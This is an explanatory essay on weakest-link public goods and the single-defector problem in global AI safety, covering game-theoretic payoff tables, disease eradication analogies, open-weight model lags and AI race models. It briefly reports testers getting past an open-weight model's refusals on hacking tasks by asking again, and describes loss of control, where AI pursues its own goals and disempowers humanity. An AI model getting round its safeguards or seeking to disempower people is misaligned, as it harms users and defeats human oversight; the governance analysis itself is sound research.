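# Weakest-link public goods and the single-defector problem in global AI safety

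## What are weakest-link and best-shot public goods?

The single-defector problem in AI governance is the worry that most states may limit their most capable AI systems while one does not, exposing everybody to the danger the others gave up benefits to avoid. The defector may have broken a limit it had accepted or never joined the agreement. Economists have studied situations with this structure since the 1980s, using sea walls and infectious diseases as examples.

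### Public goods, free riding and two small games

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped provide it. Whiteside (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, gives the classic example of a lighthouse. One ship's use of the light leaves just as much for the next, and the keeper cannot hide it from shipowners who paid nothing.

Such goods invite free riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains why. If the others produce the good, a member of the group will have it without contributing, and if they don't, one member's contribution won't bring it about. Either way, that member does better by keeping its money. A government can overcome this at home by taxing people. Nobody has that power over states, as the economist Scott Barrett points out in the International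 Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), because the United Nations cannot levy taxes and states choose for themselves whether to join a treaty.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose a contribution by either of two states, A and B, costs the contributor 3 and is worth 2 to each state. Each cell of the table lists A's net benefit first.

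| Prisoner's dilemma | B contributes | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A holds back | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B contributes, A gets 1 by contributing and 2 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets −1 by contributing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by holding back whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both hold back and get 0, although each would get 1 if both contributed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game 100 times in a row in 1950 to find out whether people would learn to reach the Nash equilibrium. The two did not defect in every round,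 and people have debated how to interpret the result ever since.

If the technology is weakest-link instead, each state receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute, and contributing costs 1. These payoffs come from a table in a textbook by Jack Hirshleifer and David Hirshleifer, which Brooks reproduces in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*.

| Trust game | B contributes | B holds back |
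|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| A holds back | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The two tables differ only in the payoff to a state that holds back while the other contributes, which is 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 here. Each state now does best by matching the other, so both contributing and both holding back are Nash equilibria. Economists call this a trust game (also an assurance game or stag hunt). Neither state can gain by exploiting the other, but a state that contributes alone loses 1, so with these numbers A should contribute only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to contribute.

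### Hirshleifer's island

Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced this second kind of problem into the theory of public goods in a 1983 paper. Its central story, which Brooks retells, is about a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of the sea wall. If the sea rises above the lowest stretch, it floods the whole island, so everyone is protected only up to that height, and building higher elsewhere adds no protection.

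Most earlier theory had assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer treated addition as one possible aggregation rule, the rule that turns individual contributions into the level of the good that everyone receives. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates three such rules with a city under attack. If the city has a single wall whose strength depends on the builders' total work, the defence is a summation good and its level is the sum of the contributions. If the attackers will come over the wall at its lowest point, the defence is a weakest-link good and its level is the smallest contribution. If the city has several walls, one behind the other, and only the highest matters, the defence is a best-shot good and its level is the largest contribution.

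### One example under all three rules

Suppose that three states, Low, Middle and High, value each unit of a public good at 2, 4 and 6 respectively, and that providing q units costs a state q²/2. A state that has already provided q units would then pay about q per unit for a small increase. If its contribution alone set the level, it would therefore stop where q equals its own valuation, at 2, 4 or 6. This is its stand-alone level. The joint optimum is the level that maximizes the three states' total benefits minus their total costs.

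| Aggregation rule | Level without an agreement | Joint optimum | Combined net benefit without an agreement | Combined net benefit at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 36 | 116 | 216 |
| Minimum | any common level from 0 to 2 | 4 | 0 to 18 | 24 |
| Maximum | 6 or 4 | 12 | 54 or 40 | 72 |

When the public good is the sum of what the states provide, each unit a state provides raises the total by one, whatever the others do. Each state therefore provides only its stand-alone level, for a total of 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. But each unit is worth 12 to the three states together, so at the joint optimum each provides 12, for a total of 36. All three then have the familiar incentive to free ride. If the others keep providing 12 each, Low gains 50 by dropping back to 2, Middle gains 32 by dropping back to 4, and High gains 18 by dropping back to 6. Low is also worse off at the optimum than without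 any agreement, because its benefit of 72 exactly equals its cost, whereas without an agreement it has a net benefit of 22.

Under the minimum rule, the temptation disappears. Suppose all three states provide 2. High would like a level of 6, but going from 2 to 3 would cost it 2.5 and would not raise the lowest contribution. If High instead cuts its contribution to 1, it saves 1.5 but loses 6, because its own stretch of wall is now the lowest and it lives behind that wall too. Matching the others is therefore the best reply for High, and also for Middle and Low, at every common level up to 2. Above 2, Low stops matching. *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2006) proves more generally that, under standard assumptions about preferences, the equilibria are exactly the common levels from zero up to the lowest stand-alone level.

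The philosopher David Hume described the two-person case in 1739–40, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part.

Free riding returns under the maximum rule. Only the largest contribution counts, so at most one state contributes. In one equilibrium, High provides 6, and the others benefit for free and have no reason to provide more. In another, Middle provides 4, and High receives 24 for free, which is more than the 18 it would net by providing 6 itself. Low cannot be the sole provider, because High would get only 12 from Low's level of 2 and would do better by providing 6 itself. High and Middle each want the other to provide the good, a structure that game theorists call chicken. Whichever state provides it stops far short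 of 12, because it counts only its own benefit.

Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods gives the polio vaccines as a real example of a best-shot good. The March of Dimes, a private American foundation, funded the research behind both vaccines with American patients in mind, and the whole world has used the results.

### What goes wrong when nobody can free-ride

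States facing a weakest-link good can still do badly, and one reason is miscoordination. All three states in the example prefer a common level of 2 to a common level of 0, yet 0 is also an equilibrium, because any state that moves away from it alone takes a loss. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods noted in *Meeting Global Challenges* (2006) that governments are hard to persuade to invest in such goods because one act of non-compliance can undo everybody's work.

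Most theorists have naturally expected the parties to reach the best equilibrium, and Varian gives an argument for this when they choose one after another. He shows that if each party sees the previous choices, only the highest equilibrium survives. High can open with 2, knowing that Middle and Low will then find it worthwhile to match. Laboratory evidence supports this argument more strongly than it supports optimism in general. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reported strong agreement with theory when subjects chose in sequence, but only partial progress when they chose simultaneously.

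Cornes and Hartley add a theoretical reason for doubt. They study softer rules, with a "weaker-link" rule under which the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still add something, and a "better-shot" rule under which the largest counts most. A weaker-link good has only one equilibrium in which everyone contributes. As the rule approaches the strict minimum, that equilibrium approaches a particular level, which is typically not the best one available. For Low, Middle and High, that level would be 12/11, or about 1.1, a little over half of what they could sustain. It is this low because, near the limit, an extra unit of effort by one state raises the common level by only a fraction of a unit, and the three states' fractions add up to one. Each state therefore gets a smaller return on its effort than it would if it were the only weak link.

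The other obstacle is that the states prefer different levels. Moving from a common level of 2 to the joint optimum of 4 gains High 6 and Middle 2, but Low loses 2. If all three reach 4, only Low has a reason to drop back. Trust and information can't change that, but a payment to Low could. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a three-page correction to a faulty diagram in the original paper, illustrates this conflict for two parties. Both gain from raising the common level until it reaches the lower of their two preferred levels. Between that level and the higher one, one party can gain only at the other's expense. If marginal costs are rising, the efficient level lies somewhere in that range.

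Under the minimum rule, the gap between the best equilibrium and the joint optimum arises because the states value the good differently. If all three had a valuation of 4, a unit would still be worth 12 to them together, but their best equilibrium would be 4, which is also the joint optimum. Under the sum rule they would still supply 12, where 36 would be best. Varian derives the same contrast for any number of identical parties. States that want roughly the same level can therefore supply a weakest-link good more easily than a summation good, but this advantage shrinks as the least interested state falls further behind the rest.

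### When the minimum rule really applies

This reasoning assumes that nobody has another way to protect themselves. Brooks objects that the assumption fails even on Anarchia, because a nervous islander can build a wall around his whole plot. Brooks supposes a square island that two people divide down the middle. Each has a seafront two side-lengths long, and the boundary between them is one side-length. The nervous owner can therefore protect himself completely with three lengths of wall, whatever the neighbour does. The neighbour then benefits from the inner wall without building it, so free riding returns, and together they build five lengths where a joint sea wall would have needed four. Cooperation is still worthwhile in this version, but the benefit is the length of wall it saves.

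The objection is sound, though how much it matters depends on the case. A country can do little on its own to protect itself from some dangers. Barrett cites a 2002 World Health Organization document on drug-resistant infections, which warned that no country, however careful at home, can keep out resistant germs carried in by travellers and trade.

Disease eradication is the clearest real example of a weakest-link good, since it is incomplete while the disease survives anywhere. In Barrett's analysis, the last infected country completes the eradication by eliminating the disease, and can then stop paying for vaccination. If that saving exceeds the cost of elimination, the countries are in a coordination game, in which each wants to act provided the others do. Barrett judges that smallpox eradication was such a game, although some poor countries lacked the means to act without help. Foreign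 assistance of about $98 million contributed to benefits of roughly $1.35 billion a year.

Barrett classes disease eradication as a prisoner's dilemma when every country would be better off with eradication, but the last country would lose by eliminating the disease even after all the others had done so. A pure minimum rule excludes this case. Under that rule, a holdout gains nothing from the others' efforts, so the last country will eliminate the disease if it prefers eradication to nobody acting. In a prisoner's dilemma, the holdout must gain something from its neighbours' success alone, such as fewer imported infections. Which of the two games the states are playing therefore depends on how much a lone defector gains from everyone else's cooperation.

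### Barrett's five classes

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett expanded the scheme to five classes of global public goods, with a chapter on each. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his table comparing them, and a shortened version follows.

| Class | Supply depends on | Example | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | the best effort by one state or one group of states | defence against asteroids | not normally |
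| Weakest link | the weakest individual effort | eradicating a disease | yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | the total effort of all states | slowing climate change | yes |
| Mutual restraint | states not doing something | non-use of nuclear weapons | yes |
| Coordination | states doing the same thing | standards for measuring time | no, once enough states take part |

Single best effort, weakest link and aggregate effort are other names for the maximum, minimum and sum rules. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, orders them by how many states must cooperate. One capable state can build a system to deflect an asteroid (single best effort), slowing climate change requires most of the large emitters but not small ones like Monaco (aggregate effort), and eradicating polio requires every state (weakest link).

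Mutual restraint is harder to classify, and its scope is disputed. Barrett includes bans on some kinds of biotechnology, such as therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Anomaly objects that a ban is a public good only if the people it covers would recognise the result as a benefit, and doubts that most people have a settled opinion about these techniques. On this view, Barrett confuses what everybody wants with what they ought to want under a particular moral theory. That seems a fair criticism of the cloning example, but it is much weaker against a ban on something nearly everyone fears.

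The class also doesn't specify how states' conduct combines, because it describes only what states do. Barrett's 2006 chapter presents protection of the ozone layer as both mutual restraint and a summation good. The damage depends on the total quantity of ozone-destroying chemicals that countries emit, so a small violation does a small amount of damage. The taboo on using nuclear weapons is closer to the minimum rule. AI Impacts notes that a state thinking of breaking it has to consider that, in the extreme case, doing so could end the taboo and lead to nuclear war.

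## Does the least careful state set the level of AI safety for everyone?

One state could end the taboo on nuclear weapons, but much of the world might survive that. Some researchers see AI as a purer case of the minimum rule. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the strongest version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if any group builds a superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive tasks) with methods and understanding like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

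On this view, everyone's safety depends only on the least restrained state. If even one state fails to refrain, the world is no safer than if none did, just as a single gap in the sea wall floods the whole of Anarchia.

The claim has three parts: developers can build a superintelligence with something like present methods, nobody could control it, and nobody elsewhere could contain it. The strict minimum rule holds only if all three are true, and even the book's admirers don't all accept them. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, praises the book on its website but remains sceptical that the current path leads to extinction.

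### The largest danger anyone creates

Suppose five states let their developers go up to level 2 on some scale of danger, and a sixth lets its developers go up to level 7. If the least restrained state sets the level for everyone, then everyone lives with level 7. A minimum rule for restraint is therefore also a maximum rule for danger. In this sense danger is like a best-shot public good, where the largest single contribution sets the level for everyone, except that nobody wants it.

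With AI, the weak link is the state that wants AI most, whereas on the island it was whoever valued the wall least. Suppose Low, Middle and High each decide how far to push their own AI, and each step is worth 2 to Low, 4 to Middle and 6 to High. The furthest level that any of them reaches, D, creates a danger that lowers every state's payoff by D²/2.

If each state were alone in the world, Low would stop at 2, Middle at 4 and High at 6, because any further step would add more danger than it is worth to that state. But in a shared world, once High is at 6, restraint by Low and Middle protects nobody. They follow, because moving up to 6 gains each of them 8 and adds no danger. All three end up at 6 with a combined net benefit of 18, although they would have 24 if they all stopped at 4. They could also get stuck above 6, since no state can lower the danger by retreating alone.

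Compared with that outcome, an agreement to stop at 4 would leave Low better off by 6, Middle better off by 2, and High worse off by 2. Only High would have a reason to break it. So far this is an ordinary weakest-link problem, and a payment to High could solve it.

### A prize for falling short

The analogy with the sea wall weakens when a state can gain from being ahead of the others. In Hirshleifer's game, a state that falls short saves some effort but gains nothing else. A state that exceeds a limit on AI may gain a commercial or military lead, which will be larger the more the others hold back. AI Impacts expected in 2016 that fear of such an advantage could start a race in which states put speed before safety.

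Suppose that each step of lead over the next state is worth a further 3. If the three states have agreed to stop at 4, this is what each would gain by breaking the agreement alone:

| State | Best level without a prize | Gain from defecting | Best level with a prize | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 4 | 0 | 7 | 4.5 |
| High | 6 | 2 | 9 | 12.5 |

Now even Low has a reason to defect. If all three compete for the lead, they won't stop before level 9. At that point nobody is ahead, so nobody has the prize, and their combined net benefit is −13.5, which is worse than if they had built nothing. Similarly, a prize of 2 for holding back alone would turn the earlier trust game into the prisoner's dilemma.

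A state can enjoy the prize only if it survives. On the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concedes that a reckless state might gamble if AI had a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but considers those odds far too favourable. For classifying AI limits, it is enough that some governments may believe in the prize, whether or not a state that understood the danger would defect.

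This puts AI limits in Barrett's mutual restraint class, alongside nuclear non-proliferation, where many states have an incentive to keep what they should give up. Disease eradication is a weaker comparison, since no country gains an advantage over its rivals by harbouring polio. The mutual restraint class does not specify how states' conduct combines, so AI limits can belong to it and still follow the minimum rule. In his table, Barrett judges that weakest-link goods sometimes need financing and that mutual restraint does not, presumably because refraining requires no spending. That judgment fits AI badly, because a state that gives up a valuable lead may still want something in return.

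### Safety research and its adoption

"AI safety" also covers research into how to make powerful systems safe. AI Impacts treats the technical problems, such as giving a system the intended values and keeping it under control, as a single best effort, meaning that one capable country could solve them for everyone, much as one country could deflect an asteroid. It therefore expects governments to make a serious attempt, provided they are not racing each other. It says mutual restraint applies to a different problem, the temptation for whoever controls a superintelligence to keep its benefits for one country or one group of allies. Its analysis assumes that governments lead the development of superintelligence, but private companies lead frontier work today.

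Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, divide the field among three of Barrett's classes. The sixteen contributors come from institutions including Oxford University, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise. They place these parts of AI safety in each class:

| Class | Part of AI safety | Reason |
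|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | shared standards for assessing safety | they need broad participation |
| Weakest link | basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI | unsafe development in one place can endanger all |
| Single best effort | breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) or robustness | everyone can use a method once somebody has found it |

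The first row is doubtful. The paper argues for broad participation in standards partly to prevent "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. If a single lenient country can take them in, standards are closer to a weakest-link good, and the number of participants matters less than which countries stay out.

The last row applies only if whoever makes the discovery shares it. Blomquist and colleagues explain that a state might refuse because safety work is often hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. Better methods for interpreting what happens inside a model, for example, help overseers but may also help a rival's engineers build stronger and riskier systems. The paper suggests sharing the parts that can be separated, such as testing protocols and incident response plans, and passing more sensitive results through trusted intermediaries.

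Other states also have to adopt the discovery. Suppose one laboratory finds a method that cuts a project's chance of causing a global catastrophe from 30% to 1%. Five states require their developers to use it, but a sixth doesn't, because the method slows its developers down. The research was a best-shot good, but the protection it gives the world depends on the sixth state. A safety discovery doesn't remove the weakest link unless it is easy enough to adopt, or useful enough, that the least careful developer wants it.

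### When the outlier matters and when everyone does

How dangerous is that sixth state to the world? Under the minimum rule, only the least careful state counts, so the global risk is 30%. But each state's projects might cause a catastrophe for separate reasons. The world then escapes only if every state escapes. If the risks are independent and the states' individual chances of causing a catastrophe are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the combined risk is

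1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

For five states at 1% and one at 30%, this gives 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.7, or about 33%. The table compares the two rules in that case and in a world of five equally careful states.

| Individual risks | Minimum rule | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Five states at 1%, one at 30% | 30% | 33% |
| The same, but the outlier improves to 1% | 1% | 6% |
| The same, but the five careful states improve to 0% | 30% | 30% |
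| Five states at 10% | 10% | 41% |
| The same, but one state improves to 1% | 10% | 35% |
| The same, but all five improve to 1% | 1% | 5% |

The choice of rule hardly matters when one state is reckless, because nearly all the danger comes from that state and domestic measures in the careful states cannot bring the total risk below 30%. With five similar states, however, the minimum rule puts the risk at 10%, while independent risks compound to about 40%. That danger is spread across all five, so reforming any one state leaves most of it in place.

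A careful state's remaining risk still matters when a neighbour's is larger. If the states' risks are independent, cutting one state's risk by a percentage point lowers the combined risk by one point times the chance that no other state causes a catastrophe. In the first case, this is 0.95 points for the outlier and 0.67 points for a careful state. The outlier matters more mainly because it can cut 29 points before it reaches the others' level, while each of them has only one point left to cut.

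When all the risks are small, the combined risk is close to their sum. For example, five states that each pose a 1% risk create a combined risk of 4.9%. AI safety then behaves like a summation good, and states again have an incentive to free ride.

Which rule is more realistic depends on why projects fail. If every project's outcome depends on the same unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control a superintelligence, then the less careful projects fail whenever the most careful one does, and the combined risk equals the largest individual risk. Failures are closer to independent when they have separate causes, such as a theft in one country and a faulty test in another. Both kinds of cause are plausible, so the combined risk for five similar states probably lies between 10% and 41%.

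The distinction makes no difference to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If building a superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, one builder brings the risk to 100% under either rule, and no precaution by anyone else lowers it. The least careful state alone determines everyone's safety only in this case, because at any lower probability the other states' conduct can matter too.

### How one jurisdiction can undo the restraint of the rest

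The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president. Its Technical Governance Team has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and has considered how a state could defeat an agreement it has not joined.

The most direct route is for the outsider to build the system itself. A government may rush to build superintelligence if it thinks it can succeed before anyone can stop it. Other states would probably try to sabotage the project. But if they have their own chips and doubt that sabotage will work, they may abandon the agreement and race as well.

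A permissive jurisdiction, meaning a state or territory that allows AI development which others forbid, can do similar damage without a national project by taking in laboratories and researchers from stricter countries. The MIRI team points out that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of emigrants could make a large difference. A government inside the agreement could also secretly move forbidden research there, where inspectors don't visit. Even the suspicion of this would weaken the other members' trust.

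Developers can use data centres remotely, so a permissive jurisdiction with many AI chips could rent them to a laboratory anywhere. An outsider with few chips could also rent them from companies inside the agreement. The MIRI proposal would have members gather their chips into monitored clusters and check what people use them for. This would address the renting of members' chips, but a non-member that already owned many chips could still rent them out.

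Economic competition works more slowly. Firms in a permissive jurisdiction don't pay to comply with limits, so they can undercut firms that do. The firms that lose business then have a reason to lobby their own governments against joining. The MIRI team adds that a firm close to superintelligence would make huge profits if it succeeded, but would never pay for the damage if it killed everyone. Its incentives are therefore worse than its country's.

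Finally, one state's refusal can prompt others to stay out or quit. Members have to monitor non-members, and the fewer members there are, the larger each one's share of the cost. This is hardest on small countries, which have smaller economies and less developed intelligence services. The earlier example suggests a more basic reason. Once High has gone from 4 to 6, it has set the level of danger for everyone, so Low and Middle lose their reason for restraint and gain by following it.

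The people making these arguments want states to sign an agreement that none has signed. The arguments show that there are ways around the agreement, but not how much each would be used. A laboratory that moves abroad, for instance, would still need chips and electricity there, which limits the number of countries where it could usefully go.

### Open-weight models

There is more evidence about another route, the release of model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access.

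*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users and withdraw it. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses those options, and users can remove many of the safeguards that remain. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

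The most capable model that anyone has published therefore sets the level of capability available to everyone, whatever the law in other countries. That level cannot be lowered afterwards, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The islanders, by contrast, could repair a low stretch of wall before the next storm.

How much protection limits on closed models still give depends partly on how long open-weight models take to reach the same level. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and looks for the date when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded it. The research group Epoch AI collects similar comparisons in *Open-weight models*, and AISI compares models on hacking tasks and simulated attacks on computer networks.

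| Ability and date | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days | Raschka |
| General, January to May 2026 | leading models, on average | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
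| Hacking, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4–7 months | AISI |

Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The gap looks even smaller on a different index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on it in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other leading closed models at 53.

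The choice of test can also make the gap look larger. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months where the test questions were public but 8–10 months where they were private. One possible reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public questions.

It isn't clear that the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. AISI measured a lag in hacking of 6–10 months for models released during most of 2025, and later a shorter lag of 4–7 months. But Epoch AI found that the average lag in general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI also warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

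These figures all compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Even so, the measured delay is months rather than years, and the leading developers were still improving their models during that time. If most states froze frontier development and one permissive jurisdiction did not, its developers would be catching up with models that had stopped improving, at a speed that would depend on their supply of chips.

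Existing policy may overlook open models, which, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw after release. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risk of frontier models applied to certain closed models and reportedly left open ones out.

### Which states are links in the chain

Only a state with the means to build a dangerous system can be the weakest link, however careless other states' laws are. Polio can survive anywhere, but training a frontier model requires large numbers of advanced chips, and a few companies in a few countries control their production. The MIRI team concludes that many of the problems posed by outsiders disappear if they don't have the chips. Blomquist and colleagues say that most risks may originate in a handful of countries, although the consequences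 would affect everyone.

The minimum therefore applies to the states that could build such a system, plus any place where a capable developer could set up or rent what it needs. An agreement is easier to negotiate than polio eradication in that it needs fewer parties at the start, but harder in that those states have the most to gain from AI. In the earlier example, leaving Low out of the agreement changes nothing if High also stays out.

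More states may also become capable as the cost of training falls. Better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a project needs, although the MIRI team thinks a state with little computing power would need many years to cancel out a coalition's advantage that way. For any harm that requires only running a model, open weights add capable actors much faster, because a group that could never have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro can download it.

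### Which harms other states can contain

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues for international cooperation partly on the grounds that AI-related harms cannot be contained within jurisdictions, but that claim is too broad. Blomquist and colleagues observe that many immediate safety problems, such as unreliable infrastructure, first appear locally or regionally. Some harms that cross borders meet defences on the other side, like the inner wall around a nervous islander's plot in Brooks's example.

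Defences in other states can considerably reduce the combined risk. In the example, the outlier has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and its five neighbours have a 1% chance each. If defences elsewhere could stop two thirds of the catastrophes that would begin in the outlier, its effective risk would fall to 10% and the combined risk would fall from 33% to about 14%. The outlier would still be the largest source of danger, but it would no longer determine the overall level of safety by itself.

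Hacking is the best current example. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and AISI treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

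An October 2026 finding by Epoch AI supports the critic. Its researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had fixed the weaknesses, but publishing the fixes before shipping them gave attackers a head start. Several months of preparation therefore help only those who can install repairs quickly.

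For other harms, defence may not work at all. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish loss of control, in which AI pursues its own goals and disempowers humanity, from misuse, in which people cause a catastrophe with AI. They expect humanity to lose control by default if developers build superintelligence soon, and no neighbouring state could protect itself from that. They are also pessimistic about some kinds of misuse, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, a permissive jurisdiction could endanger everyone even without building superintelligence, by releasing a model that helps people make such weapons.

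## Why would a state defect if it would share in the catastrophe?

A government that lets its developers build or release such a system would suffer any resulting catastrophe along with everyone else. Whether that prospect restrains it depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, how much it would lose, and what it expects to gain if all goes well.

### A lone state's gamble

Suppose every other state is holding back and one government is deciding whether to race for superintelligence. If it races, it suffers a catastrophe with probability p and loses C. Otherwise it succeeds and gains V. Both amounts are measured against what it would have by holding back too. On average, racing pays if (1 − p)V is greater than pC, or in other words if

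C/V < (1 − p)/p.

The right-hand side is a break-even ratio. The government races if it thinks the catastrophe is fewer times as bad as success is good.

| Chance of catastrophe, p | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 15% | 5.7 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a government that considers catastrophe ten times as bad as success is good will race, but one that considers it thirty times as bad will not. If the risk is 95%, only a government that considers catastrophe far less bad than success is good would race.

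A state deciding alone also ignores the other states' losses. Suppose racing has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe (p), success is worth 1 to the state (V), and it would lose 10 in a catastrophe (C). Racing then gains the state 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average. If five other states would each lose 10 in the same catastrophe, their expected losses total 2.5, before counting any harm to them from the racer's success. The racer's own expected loss of 0.5 gives it some reason for restraint, but that is only a sixth of the six states' combined expected loss from catastrophe.

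### When a rival may race anyway

The choice changes if somebody else is likely to race. Suppose that two racing states each have an even chance of finishing first, that only the first system matters, and that it causes a catastrophe with probability p whoever builds it. Let L be what a state loses if its rival succeeds. Against a rival that is certain to race, the state's average results are:

- by holding back, −(1 − p)L − pC
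- by racing, (1 − p)(V − L)/2 − pC

The catastrophe term, pC, is the same in both lines, so it does not affect the choice. Unless p is 100%, racing is better by (1 − p)(V + L)/2, however bad the catastrophe would be.

In practice a government has to guess what its rival will do. If the risk is 15%, V is 1 and C is 50, the ratio of C to V is far above break-even, so the state would never race alone. How sure it must be that its rival will hold back then depends on how much it fears losing.

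| Loss if the rival succeeds, L | The state races if it thinks the rival's chance of racing is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 50 (as bad as the catastrophe) | 23% |

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example near the bottom of this table. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese domination and a loss of control as equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival chooses the 10% risk, even though this endangers all of humanity.

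All this assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe rises from 15% to 20% when both states race, because each takes fewer precautions. A state with an L of 1 then does better to hold back, even if its rival is certain to race, while a state with an L of 10 still does better to race.

### Two unequal states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out a fuller version for two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, building on an earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each state either pauses, which makes its AI perfectly safe, or races, which leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. They chose 15% with surveys of AI researchers in mind, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of control at 10% or more.

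Four quantities then decide what the states do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the lead that one state (the frontrunner) has over the other (the laggard).
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states. Because a safe win is worth 1, C is also the ratio of catastrophe to success.
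- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formula one of the two states always wins, so σ works as the amount of luck in the contest.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the other state pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a state's lead. If Δ = 0 and σ = 0.1, each state has a 50% chance of winning when both pause or both race. If only one races, its chance rises to 82% and the other's falls to 18%.

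From this the appendix derives two thresholds for each state. Let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85 here), let B be (1 − s)/σ, and let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state whose rival pauses will pause too if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

A state whose rival races will still pause if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

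For evenly matched states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. Both states race below 1.6, and both pause above 8.9 whatever they expect of each other. Between the two thresholds, they are in a trust game.

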